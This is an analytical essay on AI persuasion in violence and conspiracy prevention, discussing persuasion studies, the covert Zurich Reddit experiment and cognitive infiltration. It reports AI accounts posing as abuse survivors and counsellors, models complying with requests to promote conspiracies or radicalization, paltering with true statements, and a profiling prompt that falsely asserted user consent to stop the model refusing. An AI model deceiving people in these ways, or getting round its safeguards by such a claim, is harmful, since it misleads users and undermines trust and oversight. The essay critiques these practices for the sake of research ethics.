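A model told to argue for chemtrails without lying could write that in 1950 the US Navy sprayed bacteria over San Francisco to study how a biological attack would spread. It could add that aircraft in several countries release chemicals to make clouds produce rain, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. These statements are all true, but a reader who then sees a white trail behind an airliner will probably conclude that the plane is spraying chemicals. The model would have left out that the trail is ice, which forms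 when water vapour in the exhaust freezes, and that none of the three examples involves passenger flights.

The accuracy scores support this explanation. In the earlier version of the paper, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. This comparison is weaker than the main results because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to accurate conversations. Theories with more truth in them may be both easier to support with accurate claims and easier to believe.

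Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is hard to detect. A person or program that checks the chemtrails argument one sentence at a time will find nothing false. A recruiter could similarly list real crimes by members of a minority, with correct names and dates, and never mention how rare such crimes are. Catching these omissions means asking what a well-informed person would have added, which takes judgement and knowledge of the subject.

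Debunkers can also mislead people with true statements. An AI that argues against a theory of government poisoning might describe every safeguard now in place but omit the programmes in which officials experimented on people without their knowledge. The user would then have a more accurate belief about the theory but a less accurate picture of the government. A service that promises honesty should therefore have reviewers check individual claims and also read whole conversations for missing context.

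### Some models refuse and others do not

GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and safeguards have changed since. The fourth experiment, with the remaining 1,272 participants, compared four frontier models, the most capable their developers offered. The models had their normal safeguards, but the prompt allowed them to lie. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth across the models. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which almost entirely refused its instructions to promote the theories and mostly argued against them instead.

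Despite that refusal, GPT-5.2 debunked theories about as well as older models had when it was used in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*. A developer can apparently build a model that argues well against false theories but will not argue for them. The experiment comparing the four models had about 320 people per model if the groups were equal, which was enough to show a difference as large as the one between GPT-5.2 and the others, but not to rank the other three reliably.

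Researchers can also compare models by whether they try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a test for this, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. One model plays a user, the model being tested is told to change that user's mind, and a third model judges whether each reply tries to do so. Because no human reads the arguments, researchers can include topics they could not test on participants. Many leading models complied. In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user to join the Islamic State.

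Newer models have diverged in their willingness to argue for harmful positions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on plainly harmful topics such as radicalization. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any trick to get round its safeguards. But even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15 to 20 per cent of the time.

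GPT-5.1 argued for most conspiracy theories on request, while GPT-5.2 argued for hardly any. OpenAI may have changed the model between versions, but the two tests also used different prompts, and explicit permission to lie may make a well-trained model more likely to refuse. Either way, a prevention service cannot assume that a model will behave the same way under a different prompt or in the next release.

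Open-weight models, whose files developers publish, matter most for misuse because anyone can run them privately and no company can withdraw access. Begmuratov (2026), in *Reproducing FAR.AI’s study on LLMs*, asked four of these models to promote 100 conspiracy claims, and they tried to do so in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. The safety training of small models was also less effective in Uzbek, a language with relatively little training text. This five-week student project measured only whether the models attempted persuasion, but its results agree with those of the larger studies.

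This is evidence that some models will try to radicalize a simulated user. Whether they would succeed with a real user is unknown. The results on conspiracy theories do not answer that question, because joining a violent group is a much bigger step than changing a belief rating on a slider.

### Training a model to persuade

The models discussed so far had no special training in persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what such training adds. Their three experiments collected 76,977 responses from British adults and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The models argued for an assigned position. Participants then rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group. The experiments concerned ordinary political opinions, so the numbers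 do not transfer directly to conspiracy theories, let alone to extremism.

The most effective training method used a second model to choose replies. The researchers recorded more than 56,000 conversations and how far each one moved the participant, then trained the second model on this data to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn of a new conversation, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. For open-weight models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The simpler method of training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

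A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

Persuasiveness tended to rise as accuracy fell. When prompted for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the strongest model, prompt and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points. Those conversations each contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate.

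The falsehoods do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but for the same number of claims, having more false ones did not help. A model that tries to supply as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones.

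This looks inconsistent with Study 3, where removing false claims eliminated most of the persuasive effect of promotion. The difference is probably due to the subject matter, since true evidence exists for both sides of debates about rent control or defence spending, but there is little to support a claim that the moon landings never happened. The instruction to fabricate also raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive lying can be.

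Improving accuracy does not always reduce persuasion. The training by imitation improved accuracy by almost 5 percentage points without changing persuasiveness, and the truth constraint did not clearly make debunking less effective. The danger comes from rewarding a model only for changing minds. A prevention service that fine-tuned its chatbot to produce the largest falls in extremist belief would risk the same loss of accuracy, and would probably notice the falls in belief before the inaccuracies.

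### Does defensive research help the wrong people?

Researchers who test AI persuasion to guard against it also show others that it works. Kowal and colleagues worry that terrorist groups, which already use AI, could use it to radicalize vulnerable people at scale. Whether published research makes this more likely depends on whether it gives would-be misusers something they lack.

People who want to use AI to promote conspiracy theories already have models that will do it. Standard GPT-4o did so for anyone who asked, and open-weight models still do. They don't need much help with the prompt either, since the most obvious instruction in the political experiments produced about four fifths of the effect of the best one. Keeping prompts secret would therefore do little to prevent misuse, and it would stop other scientists from repeating the experiments or checking whether a model had been allowed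 to lie. A published debunking prompt also shows readers how to write the promoting version.

Whether to publish general findings is harder to decide, but on balance the case for publishing them is strong. A propagandist who learns that specific claims persuade better than stories, and that personal data adds little, can avoid wasted effort. But propagandists have long presented readers with lists of supposed facts, and developers learned from the same findings that standard safeguards had done nothing to stop GPT-4o and that a simple instruction about accuracy cut the harm by more than half.

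Training data deserves more caution, because the most effective method used conversations paired with a measure of how much each one changed someone's views, and such data is expensive to collect. Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and summary data but withheld the raw conversations for privacy reasons. Costello and colleagues made theirs public online, including those in which the AI promoted conspiracy theories. That release probably helps little with training, since 9,000 hand-picked conversations produced no gain in the political experiments, but it does supply ready-made false arguments.

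A successful prevention service would produce a much more dangerous dataset. It would contain conversations with people drawn to violence and show what raised or lowered their support for it. A judge model trained on these records to recognize replies that reduce support for violence would, in effect, also learn which replies increase it. Anyone who obtained the model could use it to pick the replies with the lowest scores. The service would already have to protect its records for its clients' sake, and the risk of misuse is a further reason not to share them freely or train a persuader on them.

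Models with their safeguards removed carry the most direct risk, since they require no skill from the user and nobody can recall the copies. FAR.AI's altered model did little better than the standard one at promoting conspiracy theories (13.6 against 11.9 points, a difference that may be chance), because the standard one also complied. An altered model would have a far greater advantage in terrorist recruitment, where the more careful models now refuse. As ordinary models become safer, people have more reason to steal or publish an unsafe one.

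Research of this kind has probably also improved some products. FAR.AI gave its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before wider release, and according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, newer versions of their models then made far fewer attempts to persuade on harmful topics. The companies might have made these changes anyway, and FAR.AI is not a neutral judge of its own influence. The improvement also did not always last. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that improved, but its successor complied with almost every request. Outsiders learned of this reversal through repeated public testing. Such testing can do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one that will comply and is capable enough.

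Misusers most often lack an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid, and that few people may choose to sit through a long, fact-filled political argument with a machine. Published prompts and datasets do not solve that problem. The same problem limits prevention services at least as much, because they must attract people who do not want their minds changed, while a recruiter can attract people by telling them their suspicions were right. A service therefore gains little from building an unusually persuasive model, which would be less accurate and worth stealing. An ordinary model that refuses to promote violence, with a truth constraint and closely guarded records, would keep most of the benefit and add much less to what misusers already have.

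## The Reddit experiment: persuasion without consent

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on Reddit users. These were ordinary people discussing everyday opinions, not extremists, but a prevention service that cannot attract the people it most wants to reach might be tempted to approach them in the same way. The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta". The researchers posted more than 1,500 AI-written replies from 34 accounts without telling the posters, the moderators or Reddit.

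The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One account claimed, in the first person, that a 22-year-old woman had abused him when he was 15. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

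### What the accounts did and how well it worked

An anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas, to match the forum's style. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually under an hour, so that the speed would not look suspicious.

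The profiling prompt also falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers presumably added this claim to stop the model from refusing.

Posters awarded deltas to 18.0 per cent of the personalized replies, 16.8 per cent of the generic ones and 9.0 per cent of those in the forum's style, compared with 2.7 per cent for human commenters. Most of those people put less work into a reply than the system did by writing 16 drafts, but the personalized replies also had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of the forum's experts, defined as active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

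These figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but the comparison between AI and people was not randomised. They also left out every post that later disappeared, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If stubborn posters were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate among the remaining ones would be too high. Even if none of the missing posts had led to a delta, the overall AI rate would fall only from about 15 to about 7 per cent, which is still more than twice the human rate. But posters can award a delta when they concede only a minor point, and nobody asked them weeks later what they thought. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* adds that the study did not control for bots and trolls among the posters.

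Profiling people seems to have made the replies little more persuasive. The personalized replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, which could easily be due to chance, although the experiment was too small to rule out a real advantage of several points. Personal information also added very little in the much larger British experiments on political persuasion.

The invented identities make the results even harder to interpret. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 42.9 per cent, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and in 64.7 per cent it appealed to personal experience. These percentages are approximate, because a language model labelled the comments and the researchers checked its identity labels on only 100 of them. No condition required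 the AI to be honest about itself, so nobody can tell how many deltas it earned through its arguments rather than its invented identities.

### The ethics review and the outcome

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers did not follow it. The moderators report that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

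The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule, and that one of them had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. The story of the abused boy passed this check, so they evidently did not count false testimony as harm.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities. At first it defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently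 stopped using the data.

Ethics committees sometimes allow research without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the usual conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. Research within a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, as research in a school would. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study too risky to qualify. She concedes that a committee might not have foreseen the posing, but it could easily have foreseen the need to ask the moderators.

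### Four separate wrongs

Critics mostly condemned the study as a whole, but it combined four wrongs that can occur separately and call for different remedies.

Hidden AI authorship deprives readers of information they use to judge how far to trust a text. Readers who think a person wrote it may assume that the writer has something to lose if caught lying. Labeling the text as AI-written solves this problem. Hidden authorship is probably the mildest of the four when the content is accurate, because an argument is equally sound whoever wrote it, but it still breaks the rules of a forum whose members want to talk to people.

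People can know they are talking to an AI without knowing what it is meant to do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), participants agreed to use an AI assistant in a study where they might encounter persuasive information. They did not know that some of their assistants had confidential instructions to argue against their view on one policy. On r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, the intent to persuade was open, because the rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view. The researchers there hid only their reason for persuading and the profiles behind some of the replies.

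False personal claims give readers false evidence. Readers cannot check whether a stranger survived abuse, and it would be unkind to cross-examine someone who says so. Labelling the writer as an AI would expose most of these claims, but an operator could still have a labelled chatbot pass on an invented survivor's story. A human troll who invents a trauma commits the same wrong. An AI can avoid it by telling a real person's story with permission and making clear whose it is.

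Experimenting on people without consent would have been wrong even if every comment had been honest and labeled as AI-generated. The researchers used people's time, trust and posting histories for their own purposes and gave them no chance to decline. The experiment also harmed the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that rules based on individual consent overlook this kind of harm, and that researchers may need to consult communities as well.

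### Is an honest debunking dialogue manipulation?

A service could avoid all four wrongs and still be accused of manipulating people. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers define it in three main ways.

One view is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Allen Wood describes it as influence that undermines the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought clearly. A debunking dialogue does fairly well by this standard. When Costello and colleagues took away the AI's facts and reasoning, it lost most of its effect, so the dialogue seems to work mainly by giving people reasons. The amount of information is more troubling. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because it could produce more information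 faster. Coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Nobody can check 26 factual claims in eight minutes, so participants must have taken many of them on trust. That isn't irrational if the source is reliable, as when people trust a good doctor. Short replies also lowered conspiracy beliefs about as well as long ones, so a service can reduce this worry by keeping replies short, with little loss of effect.

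Robert Noggle's theory treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulator's own standards, for instance by making them believe something he thinks is false or fear something he thinks is harmless. An operator who believes the facts in a debunking dialogue is not doing this, even if one of them turns out to be wrong. Paltering counts as manipulation because the persuader knows that the true statements will leave a false impression. Telling a model to argue against whatever theory the user names arguably counts too, because the operator knows that some of those theories, such as MK Ultra, are true and is willing to mislead the people who hold them. Instructing the model to concede when the user is right would remove this objection.

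The third approach focuses on secrecy and the exploitation of weakness. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three authors, specifies that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. On this view, influence can be manipulative even when the statements are true and the outcome is good. If a man gives up a violent ideology because of an influence he could not see, the decision is still not fully his own. A dialogue that states its aim avoids the charge of manipulation, because he can take that aim into account. DebunkBot was introduced as neutral, which hid its aim, but only until its first reply.

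Other philosophers object that manipulation can be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. If a chatbot told a lonely teenager that it would be disappointed in him unless he left his group, it would be openly exploiting his loneliness. Openness is therefore probably not enough, and a service should also avoid using a client's grief, fear or need for company as leverage.

| Conversation | Bypasses reasoning? | Tricks the person? | Secretly exploits weakness? |
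|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, aim declared | No | No | No |
| Accurate, aim hidden | Mostly not | No | Hidden, though it may exploit nothing |
| True but misleading by omission | Partly | Yes | Usually |
| Invented survivor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The theories differ most on dialogue that is accurate but has a hidden aim. The operator of a covert prevention programme would claim to offer this kind of dialogue.

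### The case for secrecy

People drawn to violence rarely volunteer to have their minds changed, so a service that waits for volunteers may spend its time on people who already have doubts. Violence also kills people who never consented to it. Police officers deceive suspects to prevent murders, and few people object. A supporter might argue that if a few secret conversations could save a life, saving it should take priority over the target's right to know who is talking to them.

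This argument assumes covert persuasion works, and the best evidence is discouraging. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some people to a different version for eight weeks. Whenever universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) came up naturally, this version argued against the person's opinion of it. Opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. In a separate group, a single conversation that was plainly meant to persuade moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

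The assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation in which it did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Among those who did hear its arguments, opinions shifted by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because one or two passing sentences make a weak argument. The researchers had picked the subject because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change.

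An open service would not need many volunteers to do better than the covert assistant. When Foote and colleagues openly invited abusive Reddit users to talk with a chatbot, about one in eight accepted. If one in eight people accepted a persuasive conversation and moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the average change across everyone invited would be 0.045, more than the covert assistant achieved. But this average doesn't show who changes, and the seven who refuse might include the most dangerous person. A bot that posed as a fellow member of an extremist forum could also argue much more directly than the assistant did. The Zurich accounts argued directly with some success, but their targets had asked for an argument. Nobody has published a test of either method on people who support violence.

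The comparison with police work also fails for most targets. Officers usually need grounds for suspecting a particular person before they deceive him. A covert persuasion programme would choose people by their opinions, and almost none of them would ever have been violent. People who have done nothing wrong are entitled to make up their own minds without a hidden agent steering them, even if their opinions are ugly. When societies restrict innocent people to protect others, as in a quarantine, they do it openly and the people affected can challenge it. The target of a secret programme cannot complain about errors, correct a false profile or dispute who may choose the beliefs it attacks. Secrecy is easiest to defend when specific evidence shows that someone is planning an attack, but then the police have more reliable tools than a chatbot.

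Covert persuasion is likely to be discovered, and discovery would do harm. Only 13 of the Zurich researchers' 34 accounts were still active when the moderators published their list, because Reddit had already removed others for breaking its rules, though not necessarily for using AI. The researchers wrote that no user had ever suspected the accounts of being AI. Even the restrained assistant in Velez and colleagues' study was rated slightly more biased and more intent on persuading its users, who were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Members of an extremist movement who already believe that the state sends agents to deceive them would learn that they were right. They would then have good reason to distrust every open chatbot and counsellor, including those who had never deceived anyone.

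### Less deceptive ways to learn the same things

The Zurich researchers' claim that they had no alternative looks weak. The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. That method cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but studies with consenting participants have since answered much of the question. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. They also found that the AI was almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Velez and colleagues then tested persuasion in ordinary use.

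Researchers can leave participants some choice even when studying deception. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants consented to a study of conversations with an AI, but did not know that it had a hidden incentive. The researchers avoided illegal and extreme subjects and explained the incentive afterwards. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone who had talked to the AI that promoted conspiracies received a correction before leaving. Participants in both studies did not know exactly how the researchers would mislead them, but they could refuse to take part, and they learned the truth the same day.

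A forum's members can also decide together whether to take part in a study. The r/ChangeMyView moderators had helped with earlier studies and said they were happy to assist researchers who approached them first. They might have refused this one, but that is no reason not to ask. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich experiment but defend the need for public-interest experiments. A prevention service could similarly use a labelled account, approved by the forum's moderators, that offers a conversation and leaves alone anyone who declines.

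### What valid consent would require

A general warning about persuasive information may be enough for a low-risk experiment with a full explanation afterwards. A service cannot justify being that vague, because it does not need uninformed users in order to measure anything. It should tell people that they are talking to an AI, who operates it, what it will try to change their mind about, who can read the conversation, and what would make the operator call the police. "This is an AI. It will argue that violence is not justified" is blunt, but it is more honest than "neutral and non-judgmental". In a small test, disclosure did not detectably weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs.

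People must also be free to decline a conversation or leave it partway through. In Crabtree and colleagues' experiment on prejudice, many more people dropped out of the conversation group than out of the control group. Although dropout is a nuisance for researchers, in a service it shows that people are exercising their right to refuse. A chatbot that begged users to stay, or had been trained to keep them talking, would gradually undermine their consent.

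Minors need extra protection because they are easier to influence and less able to foresee how a record of their opinions might harm them. US federal research rules normally require both a parent's permission and the child's agreement. In violence prevention, however, the parent may have taught the child the ideology, or may react violently on learning of the conversation. The same rules let an ethics board replace parental permission with another safeguard when it would not protect the child, as in cases of abuse. A chatbot service could similarly involve an independent adult, such as a youth worker. Until then, the chatbot should probably offer only information and referrals. The service should not rely on users to give their real age.

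Someone in a crisis may understand a consent notice and still be unable to weigh it. A person who writes that he wants to die might agree to anything that keeps the conversation going. Persuasion should wait until he is safe, and the service should then ask for his consent again. Velez and colleagues were only studying opinions about basic income, but their platform instantly alerted them to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that they could respond. A service for people at risk of violence would need at least the same alerts, with trained staff on duty.

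Prisoners may face consequences for refusing to use the chatbot, and a prisoner may suspect that the parole board wants to see him talking to it. US rules for research on prisoners require assurance that parole boards will ignore participation, and researchers must tell prisoners this in advance. A prison service could adopt the same rule and keep transcripts, except for any threats to someone's safety, away from anyone who decides on release or privileges. If a court orders a person to use the chatbot, he has not consented, even if he signs a consent form. The operator should call the programme compulsory, so that he knows he is being compelled and can contest the order.

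## Cognitive infiltration: who may decide which beliefs to change

A service that obtained everyone's consent would still have to decide which beliefs to argue against. Sunstein and Vermeule (2009), two American law professors, considered that question on a government's behalf fifteen years before DebunkBot. *Conspiracy Theories* proposed "cognitive infiltration", in which officials or their allies would enter groups that spread conspiracy theories and raise doubts, openly or under false names. In 2009, a person would have had to write every message. A language model can now write them, so objections to the proposal apply with more force to AI.

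### The diagnosis and the proposal

Sunstein and Vermeule concentrate on conspiracy theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. Their main example is the belief that the US government had a part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a 2004 poll, 49 per cent of New York City residents said that officials had known of the attacks in advance and chosen not to act. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that mental illness cannot be the main explanation for beliefs this common. They blame a "crippled epistemology", the political scientist Russell Hardin's term for having very few sources of information on a subject, and mostly wrong ones. A person who relies on such sources can reason sensibly and still reach an absurd conclusion.

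Groups make the problem worse. Suppose that after a plane crash, the first person to post in an online group blames the army. The second has no firm view and agrees. The third has read something that suggests engine failure, but goes along because two people seem more likely to be right than one. By the tenth post, ten people seem to have separate reasons for believing the theory, although they are all relying on the first person's guess. Some members hide their doubts to avoid looking gullible. Others leave, and the discussion becomes more extreme without them.

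Sunstein and Vermeule list five ways a government might respond to conspiracy theories. It could ban them, tax the people who spread them, argue against them itself, hire credible outsiders to do so, or informally encourage such outsiders to help. They recommend a mixture of the last three, carried out partly inside the groups. Their model for open participation was a team of Arabic-speaking State Department officials who had joined discussions on radical Islamist websites and disclosed their affiliation. They thought anonymous participation might achieve more but could backfire if members found out. Even then, it might help by making members suspect one another and making it harder for the group to recruit.

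The case for secrecy depends on the claim that believers resist direct correction, especially from officials, because they treat any denial as part of the plot. The DebunkBot experiments weaken that claim, because ordinary believers became less convinced after an AI openly disagreed with them. But university researchers ran that AI, and nobody has tested whether a government's chatbot could have the same effect on people who believe accusations against the government.

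The evidence also gives only moderate support to the diagnosis of isolation. In those experiments, people who had already heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as everyone else. Sunstein and Vermeule concede in a footnote that many extremists stay extreme after hearing plenty of information from various sides.

### The critics and the answer

In *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Coady (2018) accuses Sunstein and Vermeule of using "conspiracy theory" in two senses. They define it neutrally, as an explanation that refers to the secret schemes of powerful people, and accept that some conspiracy theories are true. Later they call conspiracy theories a subset of false beliefs. Coady compares this to an imaginary article called "Scientific Theories: Causes and Cures" that says it will discuss only bad theories, then writes as if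 all scientific theories were bad. The charge is partly about loose wording, since Sunstein and Vermeule repeat several times that they mean only false and harmful theories. But an official who carried out their plan would first have to sort the false theories from the true, and they say little about how to do that.

Sunstein and Vermeule argue that conspiracy theories are less likely to be true in an open society, because a free press soon exposes government secrets. Coady replies that the two secrets they cite, warrantless spying on Americans and the CIA's secret prisons, lasted for years and did their harm before any journalist revealed them. He also points out that people can count only exposed conspiracies, so the known cases cannot show how many others succeeded.

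Coady's best-known objection is that the plan defeats itself. If open societies expose government secrets quickly, they will expose the infiltrators too, and the conspiracy theorists will have been right. If the infiltrators stay hidden, the society is less open than Sunstein and Vermeule say. The objection is a little unfair, because they discuss the risk of exposure and judge it worth taking. But they can reach that judgment only by assuming a "well-motivated government" that acts when social welfare would improve, and most of the people they want to persuade doubt that the government means well. They call the assumption standard in policy analysis, but on the same page they accuse the Bush administration of spreading a false conspiracy theory about Iraq and al-Qaeda.

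Two other critics, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen and the retired theologian David Ray Griffin, were sympathetic to conspiracy theories about 11 September. Griffin held that explosives had brought down the World Trade Center, which is false. He wrote a book against the proposal, partly as satire, in which he pretends that the article's arguments are so weak that Sunstein must have planted a hidden message for careful readers. *Is Infiltration of “Extremist Groups” Justified?* (Hagen, 2010) argues that the plan conflicts with the values of an open society and cannot be justified on epistemic grounds either. In a review of Griffin's book, Hagen asks whether it can be wise to let "government agents or their allies" decide which accounts of history to undermine. People who find his views on the attacks absurd still need to answer that question, because it does not depend on those views.

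Some opponents of conspiracy theories also doubted the plan. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre calls Griffin's comparison with the FBI's covert campaigns of the 1950s and 1960s a "silly exaggeration". But it also predicts that infiltration would convert few committed believers, who already know the official account and can explain it away, and might strengthen their suspicions. A reader asked in reply whether the same reasoning would let a government infiltrate the opposition party.

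The proposal became milder in some respects but not in others. Sunstein and Vermeule (2008), in *Conspiracy Theories*, the working paper behind the article, had called infiltration "the best response". According to Coady, a chapter of Sunstein's 2014 book *Conspiracy Theories and Other Dangerous Ideas* reprints nearly the whole article but presents infiltration as one option among several. The book also says that this would not be "1960s-style infiltration" to gather evidence for prosecutions. Coady treats this assurance as a later retreat, but the sentence was already in the 2009 article. He also quotes the article as saying that officials "should" take part anonymously or under false identities, but the original has "would" and is describing one of two variants.

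Harvard Magazine's *Cass Sunstein on the constitution in the 21st century* (2014) defends Sunstein by saying that critics ignored the word "cognitive" and took "infiltration" literally. This defence is weak because Sunstein's article discusses undercover agents who physically enter groups, and warns that members might harm them or ask them to commit crimes. Sunstein has since become interested in protecting people from hidden influence, and he discussed the case for a right not to be manipulated in Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025).

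### Suspicious as a class, or one at a time?

Before an AI argues against an unfamiliar conspiracy theory, it needs some idea of how seriously to take it, and philosophers disagree about how to judge that. Dentith and Tsapos quote definitions from 2010 in which generalism is the view that people can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones. Particularism rejects this view and requires examining the evidence for each theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* traces generalism to Karl Popper, who thought that conspiracies happen but seldom succeed, because few plans turn out as intended.

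The Watergate scandal shows the risk of letting a government decide which beliefs to change. In June 1972 the police caught five men breaking into the Democratic National Committee's offices, and reporters soon learned that one of them ran security for President Nixon's re-election campaign. The White House dismissed the affair as a third-rate burglary. Anyone who suspected the president's staff at that point held a conspiracy theory that turned out to be true.

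Probability theory gives a way to combine general suspicion with particular evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anna thinks accusations of this kind are true once in a hundred times, and that the discovery about the burglar is 50 times as likely if the White House was involved. Her odds go from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34 per cent. Ben starts from one in ten and reaches about 85 per cent. A second discovery of equal weight takes Anna to 96 per cent and Ben to over 99. Their starting points hardly matter by then, because both kept responding to evidence. An AI instructed to argue against whatever theory the user names would not respond to evidence in this way. It would have told Anna in the summer of 1972 how often such accusations turn out to be false,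 and it would still have been looking for objections in 1974, the year Nixon resigned.

Most philosophers who write on the subject lean towards particularism, but the two sides may disagree less than their labels suggest. In *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, Boudry and Napolitano describe a campaign of more than a decade against generalism, a position few philosophers claim to hold. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup think the current dispute is merely verbal, because each side is right about what it means by "conspiracy theory", though they also defend a more substantial form of generalism. Dentith, a particularist, accepts in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) that certain features of some theories justify suspicion. Noordhof goes further in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories* (2025) and identifies four features that count against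 any theory that has them.

The middle position seems the most workable for an operator. The model can start out sceptical of a theory that would require thousands of people to keep a secret, or that explains away all contrary evidence, and still consider the user's evidence. The operator must also let the model concede when the user has the better argument, since none of the philosophers' positions supports instructing it to win regardless.

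### Labels that governments get wrong

The FBI's COINTELPRO programme, which ran from 1956 to 1971, is a harder case than Watergate because its victims were the people the authorities called extremists. Agents infiltrated and tried to discredit civil-rights, anti-war and feminist groups, among others. They bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. As Coady recounts, activists rather than the free press uncovered the programme, by breaking into an FBI office and stealing documents.

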